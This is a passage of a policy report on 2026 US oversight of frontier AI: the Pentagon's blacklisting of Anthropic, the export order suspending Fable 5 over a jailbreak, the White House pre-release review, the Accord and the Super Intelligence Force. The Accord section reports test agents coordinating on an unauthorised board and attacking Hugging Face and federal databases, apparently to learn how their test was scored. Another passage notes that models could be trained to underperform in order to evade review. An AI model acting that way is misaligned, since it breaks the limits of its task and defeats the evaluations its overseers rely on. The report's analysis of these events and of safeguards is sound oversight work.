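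*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum that predates the dispute, details the powers the act gives the president. Title I lets the government attach a priority rating to an order, which the company must then fill before its unrated orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the government fund new production capacity through loans, subsidies and purchases. Title VII lets the government demand information, and the Biden administration used it to require developers to report their safety tests.

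The government needs little evidence to use these powers. The president has to judge that an order promotes "national defense", a term that Congress has repeatedly widened. A company that objects to a priority rating can ask the Commerce Department for an exception and can go to court. But wilful refusal is a crime, so most companies would comply before contesting the order.

The act is poorly suited to a dispute over terms of use. A priority rating puts the government's order ahead of other customers' orders, but it does not clearly require the company to make a different product. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms. The allocation power is broader, but according to the memorandum, no president has used it since the end of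 the Cold War.

The effect of an order would also have depended on whether the limits were in the contract or in the model. An order could override a contract clause immediately. If the model refused a task, Anthropic's engineers would have had to train a new version. Hegseth never issued the order, and no court has decided whether the act can compel that kind of work.

### The supply-chain label

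On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Cloud companies that host Claude also sell to the Pentagon, so his announcement, taken literally, could have cut Anthropic off from the computers it runs on. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies were removing Claude.

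Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. They relied on two procurement laws, which differ in what they require the Pentagon to show.

Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military systems through a globalised technology industry. It allows the defense secretary to exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The department's rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The section does not let him bar a company from other agencies or make contractors cut all ties with it.

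Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It also requires a finding that milder measures would not be enough, but it covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains. A supplier may petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). The law also provides for warning a supplier and hearing its response beforehand, but the Pentagon treated the matter as urgent and skipped both steps. Its notice, which Anthropic (2026) quoted in its petition, took effect immediately and had no end date.

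Both laws work best on a supplier that is not yet inside the system. Claude was already part of Pentagon networks and contractors' products, so the department gave its staff 180 days to remove it and expected Anthropic to keep providing the service in the meantime. That delay is hard to reconcile with treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur. In April, according to press reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos. The Pentagon could also have let the contract wind down through ordinary procurement channels. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasts that option with the rarely used statute the Pentagon chose.

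### What the Pentagon feared

The Pentagon's written case against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. He also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

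In the California lawsuit, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government did not rebut this. A deployed model stays as it is until somebody installs a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The government stopped relying on the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are obscure.

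The Pentagon had practical grievances. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the commercial version and the two sides had almost solved the problem by the time of the dispute. PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, reports that the record in the Washington case also describes refusals over threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander would be right to dislike a system that might require such a call. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the technology in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

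How serious this is depends on whether a limit is a contract clause or a refusal trained into the model. Anthropic could not technically enforce its two contractual limits or see whether the military was observing them. A refusal trained into Claude is part of the weights, so the military receives it with the file. The military can find many such refusals by testing, though probably not all of them. The Pentagon already had custody of its copies of Claude. It had no control over how Anthropic would train the next version, but it has no such control over any company that sells it an AI model.

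### Two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the two laws send challenges to different courts. Judge Lin in California suspended the section 3252 label on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 label. The D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supply during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

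Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, finding for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing that the Fifth Amendment required. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252. An email counted heavily against the government. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here," which is hard to reconcile with treating Anthropic as a saboteur. According to Lawfare, a government lawyer declined during the case to say categorically whether Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings would have been lawful. Lin also made clear that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

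On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority saw "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that future restrictions would stop the model from performing a lawful mission. The court attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal of contract terms, not to its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

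The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the result in California. That is reasonable given the wording of the statutes, since section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 does not. But the rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation, because both courts considered the same officials and the same dispute.

The majority's definition is also very broad. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which nearly every software company does to its own product. A narrower definition would have a drawback, since a well-meaning supplier can make a system fail as surely as a hostile one. But the Pentagon can protect itself from a well-meaning supplier by not buying from it. Anthropic's lawyer made this point in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court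 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would rehear the case, because it had overturned panels that had sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, and its contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. They may use it for other customers, and the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from buying it. Anthropic estimates its lost business from the blacklisting in the billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic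 seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

### The June shutdown

The second order was unrelated to military contracts and concerned Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to the public in June 2026. Fable 5 was a version of the company's more restricted model, Mythos 5, and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Before the launch, testers from the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours in total looking for jailbreaks, which are ways around such safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The company expected narrower jailbreaks to turn up, and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect and study them.

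Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, but it also develops its own. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. This was the order requiring a licence to supply Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, by the national security analyst Martijn Rasser (2026), gives the fullest account of these events, but it relies partly on press reports because the letter was not officially public.

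The letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that Amazon's finding had made the White House worry about Chinese access to Mythos 5. That worry is reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to anyone who wants to exploit them, and a jailbreak that works for one customer may work for a foreign intelligence service with an ordinary account. Officials who believed this had a case for acting before the weekend and working out the details later. They may also have known more than they could publish, although The Cairo Review doubts that secret evidence of Chinese access was the main reason they acted.

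Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. It said that the model in the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, the jailbreak added little to what an attacker could already do. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the public could not check its account or Amazon's.

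Americans lost access to the models too because Anthropic could not reliably tell them from foreign nationals. A payment card and an address don't prove citizenship, and a company in Chicago may have employees from many countries on one account. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality. Nationality was also an odd way to separate safe users from dangerous ones, unless China was the whole concern, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

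Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the length of the shutdown as nineteen days. That is the total if one counts both 12 and 30 June, or counts to 1 July, when foreign users had access again. Eighteen is the better figure for how long the public went without it.

The terms of the return are much less clear than its date. De Mooy points out that the government had published neither the criteria for switching a model off nor a path to reinstatement. Without them, customers could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed something, promised something, or persuaded officials that the danger was small, nor could they judge how likely another shutdown was.

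### Export controls on a model that stays at home

Export controls were designed for things that cross borders. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations. The list can include software, and showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". The department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular activity now requires a licence. The letter needs no public hearing or published evidence, and it can take effect as soon as it arrives. Lutnick's letter had much the same effect as an "is informed" letter.

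A company that receives such an order can apply for the licence or appeal within the department. Its options in court are more limited, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A company that sues usually has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

There is a good argument that it did exceed them. When a user asks Fable 5 a question, the user receives an answer but the weights stay on the server. Rasser cites an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review* which argues that when a foreigner uses a model on American machines, the software never leaves the country. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued on the ground that no statute authorised the order. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to give clear permission before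 the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. The doctrine had been central to the Supreme Court's decision in February against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that a model's output may itself be sensitive technology, and that "export" has long included more than shipping physical goods.

The rules also generally do not cover software that its makers have published for anyone to use, so a letter that can shut down a hosted model in an evening has little force against an open-weight one.

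### The six questions

Neither order came from a committee, so the questions have to be put to the officials who gave it.

| Question | The Pentagon's exclusion | The June export order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and who picks them? | The defense secretary, whom the president chooses with the Senate's consent | The commerce secretary, chosen in the same way |
| What gives the power? | Two procurement statutes | The Export Control Reform Act, though its reach over hosted models is unsettled |
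| What could officials see? | Their own tests of the models they had; no live view of Anthropic's work | Amazon's report, and earlier tests by government staff |
| What could they stop? | The use of Claude in Pentagon work | The supply of two models to foreigners and, in practice, to everyone |
| Who can overrule them? | The president; federal courts, which have disagreed | The president; courts, on limited grounds |
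| To whom do they answer? | The president, with notice to committees of Congress | The president; they published no reasons |

### Rasser's proposal

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency. It would build on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, whose leaders the commerce secretary can currently dismiss at will. The new agency's leaders would serve fixed terms, and the law would protect its budget. It would review frontier models for up to 30 days before release, accredit outside evaluators, and publish its findings, with a classified version where necessary. In time, the agency and allied governments might recognise each other's reviews.

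For an acute threat, the agency could open a 72-hour emergency review and then order temporary safeguards. Independent experts would check the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might call for a repair and closer monitoring, while a moderate increase in what criminals could do might justify release under conditions. Rasser also insists that evaluation and legal authority are separate problems. Congress would have to write a specific emergency power, subject to judicial review, because if the agency had good evidence but no power to act on it, the government would turn to export controls again.

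In June, the 72 hours would have begun on Thursday the 11th or Friday the 12th. Evaluators could have run Amazon's technique on Fable 5, given the same code to GPT-5.5, and compared the flaws each model found. This seems feasible in three days, since Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration by the evening the letter arrived. If the results matched, the agency would have told Anthropic to repair the safeguard and watch for misuse, and Fable 5 would have stayed online. If Fable 5 had found much more, the agency could have allowed only vetted customers to use it on software and left its other uses open to everyone. Either remedy would have depended on what the model could do, which Anthropic can control far more easily than it can determine a user's nationality.

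The proposal does less well on speed. If the 30 days run from the temporary order, a mistaken order made on 15 June could have stood until 15 July, about two weeks after Fable 5 came back. The proposal would improve the size of the restriction and the reasons for it, but not necessarily its length. The 30-day review before release might not have helped much either, because government testers had already examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and Amazon's researchers still found something afterwards.

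Rasser expects people to object that companies or politicians would capture the agency. He replies that the existing system is already close to capture, because one company's claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown with no known independent check. Amazon may have acted purely out of concern for security, but a company with worse motives would find this route less attractive if an agency had to test the claim and put its name to a finding. Fixed terms and a protected budget would also help the agency's staff resist a minister, though Congress can still cut the budget and a president chooses the next director.

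A larger weakness is that the executive would keep its older powers. Unless Congress also stopped it from using export controls for this purpose, a commerce secretary who found 72 hours too long, or disliked the agency's answer, could send another letter. The agency would also have had little role in the Pentagon dispute. It could have tested whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon, which would have given both sides better evidence, but it would have had no authority to decide whether the government should use AI to watch its own citizens.

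## White House review of new models and the Super Intelligence Force

Rasser's agency would need an act of Congress. President Trump has instead relied on arrangements that he could create without Congress and that he or a successor could end the same way. In June 2026 he signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. In September six technology companies signed the Accord, a voluntary safety commitment, at the White House, and in October he set up the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force. None of these gave officials a new legal power to stop a model, but OpenAI held back a finished one for almost two weeks at the government's request.

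### Executive Order 14409

An early draft of the order would reportedly have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Interest in the idea grew after Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In May, Trump declined to sign a draft that would have given the government 90 days with each model. He said he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

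The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) puts three agencies in charge: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Trump gave them 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest performers. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting CISA and the president's advisers on science and cybersecurity.

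The order covers models based only on their hacking ability, so one that could help somebody design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it.

Suppose the maker of Heron, the imaginary model that breaks into corporate networks, accepts the invitation. The company asks whether Heron is covered, and the NSA's director decides that it is. Officials then get access to Heron for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's trade secrets. The company and the government choose "trusted partners", who receive the model before everybody else. Under the order, officials should help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. A hospital could use Heron to find security flaws in its network before criminals had the same model. After the partners have had early access, the company may release Heron to the public.

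In the text of the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so officials could follow it and still ask a company to delay its public launch by much more than a month.

The company can refuse at any stage. The order explicitly denies officials any authority to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. But it gives companies no right they could enforce in court, so Heron's maker could not sue under it if the NSA misjudged the model. Officials receive "access" to the model rather than custody of it, and that might mean only an account on the company's servers.

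The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate their searches for software flaws and distribute patches. This is probably the order's least controversial part. Without coordination, several companies may report the same flaw while nobody fixes another.

### CAISI's part

The order does not mention CAISI, the government body that already tests models before release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The order only requires the three lead agencies to consult NIST's director. The Trump administration formed CAISI by reorganising the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

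*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, May 2026) lists five developers with such agreements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway accepts that the tests may be rigorous but doubts that CAISI is independent, because it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. She would prefer a network of institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding, which could also test for harms that intelligence agencies have little reason to study, such as loss of privacy.

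Britain's AISI also depends on developers' goodwill, but it publishes some of its results, so outsiders can question them. Americans can no longer do that with CAISI's assessments. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it assesses, according to De Mooy.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June, more than a month before the framework was due. Officials had seen the model's abilities in advance. OpenAI had been discussing the launch with them since before the Commerce Department's 12 June order to Anthropic, according to a source in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June Sam Altman spoke about GPT-5.6 with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose order was still keeping Anthropic's two most advanced models offline.

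The next day Altman reportedly told employees in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed*. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 government-approved organisations, which it did not name, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and network defenders. Altman did not object to the testing, but wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

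CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions immediately, as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* describes. On 7 July, Axios reported that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch. Reuters could not verify the report, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

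The process differed from the one in the executive order. The order has officials examine a model before the trusted partners receive it, but the government was still testing GPT-5.6 while the partners were using it. The order also gave the leading role to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, but CAISI ran the additional tests and the Commerce Department reportedly gave the approval. Officials had to improvise somewhat because the framework did not exist yet, but this meant they could get a company to restrict a model before they had agreed on how to review one.

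Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained exactly what worried officials, so it is hard to judge whether the delay was worthwhile. The 13 days were easily justified if CAISI found a serious weakness and OpenAI repaired it, but if CAISI found nothing new, millions of people waited so that officials could feel more confident.

### Whether the review is still voluntary

The review is legally voluntary. As De Mooy explains, an executive order cannot create a licensing system unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted. Officials could still use older powers against a company that refused, including the Defense Production Act and the export controls they had just used on Anthropic. De Mooy thinks the laboratories probably comply because they expect resisting to harm them more than complying would.

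That explanation fits OpenAI's behaviour, but the company had other reasons to cooperate. It wanted to help shape the framework, and it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, so it had a lot to lose from a public fight with the government. It may also have sincerely wanted its model tested.

There is less evidence from later releases. The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August and invited companies to a meeting about it on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House kept the text confidential. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. In September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". He may have meant that officials gave useful advice, approved the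 launch, or both. Later that month OpenAI shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and presented the decision as its own.

For the largest American developers, the review worked as an approval requirement in the summer of 2026. OpenAI waited for permission to release GPT-5.6 widely, and Anthropic needed permission to bring back Fable 5, though Anthropic was under a legal order. OpenAI kept submitting models once the framework existed, including Astra, but this doesn't show that the government could have kept Astra off the market. The review would be voluntary in practice as well as in law if a developer could release a covered model against officials' wishes without retaliation. No developer is publicly known to have tried, although the secrecy around the review would make a quiet refusal hard to detect.

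### The Accord of 29 September

A review before release does little about models that a company is still testing, and one of the summer's most serious incidents involved such models. In July OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents in a test of hacking ability, in supposedly isolated environments. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR judged that they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so a legal duty to report incidents would not have helped much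 that week.

Other agents tried to hack into federal databases, according to a CNN report carried by WSVN, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). By September some AI executives were asking for federal regulation. Trump refused and invited them to the White House instead. Six people signed the Accord there on 29 September, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* names them: Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

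Each company made four commitments:

- internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- an external auditor to monitor it too;
- an independent committee of the board to review whether the company is keeping to the Accord.

The executives also promised to meet regularly to set best practices for the industry, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

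The Accord contains no penalties and appears to have no legal force. Trump called it a "constitution", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, but a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a company that falsely claimed to have kept its commitments. A company could avoid that risk by openly leaving the Accord.

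The Accord's membership is also uneven. Microsoft had a testing agreement with CAISI in May but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not on Hatheway's list of companies with testing agreements. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, whose models Americans can download, made no commitment.

### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December officials met representatives of the six companies and agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it would put the controls in place, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. The controls are meant to monitor the models' alignment, which is roughly whether they behave as their developers intend, and to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as the agents did at Hugging Face.

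Each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with rules the company did not write, but under the Accord each company sets its own internal standards and hires the auditor who checks them. The METR employee warned California's senators about this arrangement. The published milestones do not require any company to release its auditor's findings.

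Some of the commitments will require little extra work. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, which may be able to take on the new task. But the dates make failure easier to see, because from 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the SI Force on social media on 4 October. He prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and had ordered federal agencies to use the new term wherever the law allowed. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force coordinates the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Trump's post included no timetable and did not specify the group's powers.

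Hindustan Times, relying on media reports, describes the charter of the Super Intelligence Force. The chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The outside participants are the venture capitalist David Sacks, previously Trump's chief adviser on AI, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

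At its first meeting, on 15 October, the SI Force set up three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Ferguson's committee deals with law enforcement and responsibility, Kupor's with critical infrastructure, and Michael's with reporting and response. Clayton also leads a working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, although Clayton has said that the group will consider what Congress might do.

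Michael's job includes designing a system through which laboratories warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The charter reportedly also raises the question of whether the law should require such warnings. The Hugging Face incident is a good reason to build this system, but Michael is an awkward choice to build it. In the memorandum he wrote on Anthropic, he called the company hostile and argued for treating it as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic might now have to report its failures to him, and a company that expects an official to use its reports against it has a motive to report late. Sending the warnings to CAISI instead would reduce that problem.

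The Justice Department has a separate AI task force whose purpose is to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump directed the attorney general to create it in an executive order signed in December 2025. The department could therefore sue a state for imposing duties on AI developers while the SI Force asks the same developers for voluntary promises. The June order also makes it a priority for federal prosecutors to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

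### The 120-day report

The SI Force has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It also plans to look at dangers to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if they run from the first meeting.

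At that meeting, the White House established the group for only 120 days. Unless Trump extends it, the group will expire 12 days after the deadline for the companies' board committees to meet, which may leave it little time to do its job of checking on the Accord.

Much of the analysis will come from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which the SI Force is asking for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control over models. Clayton said that Sacks, who co-chairs the council, would lead a risk study, apparently the same project. The council's members include Zuckerberg and Huang, who both signed the Accord, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A few members come from other fields, such as nuclear energy, and the technology executives understand the industry better than most officials do. But several of them would be judging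 the dangers of products that make them money, whereas most of the scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had no such stake in their advice.

### Missing expertise and interests

All four leaders of the SI Force have law degrees. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes their careers. Clayton studied engineering before law and later ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Ferguson was a government lawyer. Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. None has a background in AI research, biology or public health, although biosecurity is one of the group's main subjects.

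The SI Force also has no members who speak for workers, consumers, state governments or allied countries. It plans to consult consumer groups, religious organisations and civil liberties advocates, but they will not vote on the report. It leaves the effects on jobs to the Department of Labor.

Clayton has defended the team for its "diverse skill sets". Officials can borrow specialists from the NSA or CAISI, and an agency head can order an agency to act, which a panel of professors cannot do. A small group of powerful officials may well get more done than Europe's 60 part-time experts. But the team's leaders may not recognise a weak technical argument from a company.

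Clayton expects oversight of AI to grow out of discussion, and has pointed to the risk models that the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out with the financial industry. The comparison leaves out those regulators' powers to inspect banks' books and punish them, which the task force negotiating with AI companies lacks.

### The six questions

The review framework and the SI Force both depend on the president, but the review gives officials a direct look at the models.

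| Question | Pre-release review | SI Force |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it, and who picks them? | Officials of the NSA, CISA, the Treasury and, in practice, CAISI; the administration | Senior officials and two outside participants; the president |
| What gives it power? | An executive order and the companies' consent | A presidential announcement and a charter |
| What can it see? | Models that companies submit | What companies and agencies report to it |
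| What can it stop? | Nothing by itself; officials may turn to other laws | Nothing, though its members run agencies with powers of their own |
| Who can overrule or dismiss it? | The president; a company can also decline | The president; it expires after 120 days unless he extends it |
| To whom does it answer? | The president, without published results | The president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles |

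### Speed, secrecy and political discretion

Supporters of the White House's approach have two serious arguments. The first is that "the risk of not being first is high," as Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal*, since a country that falls behind is more exposed to its adversaries. The second is that an executive order takes much less time than a statute. The European Commission could not enforce its rules on frontier models until two years after the AI Act took effect, while CAISI was running extra tests on GPT-5.6 within a month of Trump's order.

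The NSA also knows better than any university could which kinds of flaw foreign intelligence services exploit, and it cannot explain this at a public hearing. If it published its test questions, developers could train models to do well on them, or to do badly enough to avoid review. De Mooy, one of the framework's sharpest critics, accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release and keep some technical details secret.

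These reasons justify keeping the test secret, but not the procedures around it. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government has long published its thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of hacking ability that lead to a review. It could also set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training. Earlier American proposals put that threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. But additional training that takes little computing can make a finished model more dangerous, so De Mooy would use the threshold only as a first filter.

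She also wants a fixed time limit on reviews, after which the company could release its model unless officials invoked a specific law. Officials would have to choose from a short list of outcomes and explain their choice in writing, and the company could appeal to a different authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. It could do all this without revealing its test questions.

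Secrecy also affects competition. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies that attend the briefings know what officials expect, which start-ups have to guess. Early access also benefits customers, since a security firm that receives a powerful model two weeks before its rivals can sell its findings first. De Mooy reported in August that roughly 100 organisations had access through the government's approved list, and that the government had published no criteria for joining it.

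The most troubling possibility is that officials will favour their friends. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that the order could allow the government to use early access against companies in conflict with the administration. His worry is reasonable, because a federal judge has found that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its public criticism. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the review this way. But as long as the criteria are secret, even officials who treat every company fairly cannot prove it.

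Democrats in Congress have also criticised the SI Force. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it had no durable strategy authorised by Congress. The next president could abolish the review and the task force on the first day in office, or keep them and use the same unpublished discretion for different purposes.

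## State laws and bills in Congress for permanent US oversight

A president can end the White House review with a signature, but a statute lasts until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes that mostly require frontier developers to disclose what they are doing about serious risks. Several members of Congress want a federal regulator that could also stop a model. None of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

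### What the state laws require

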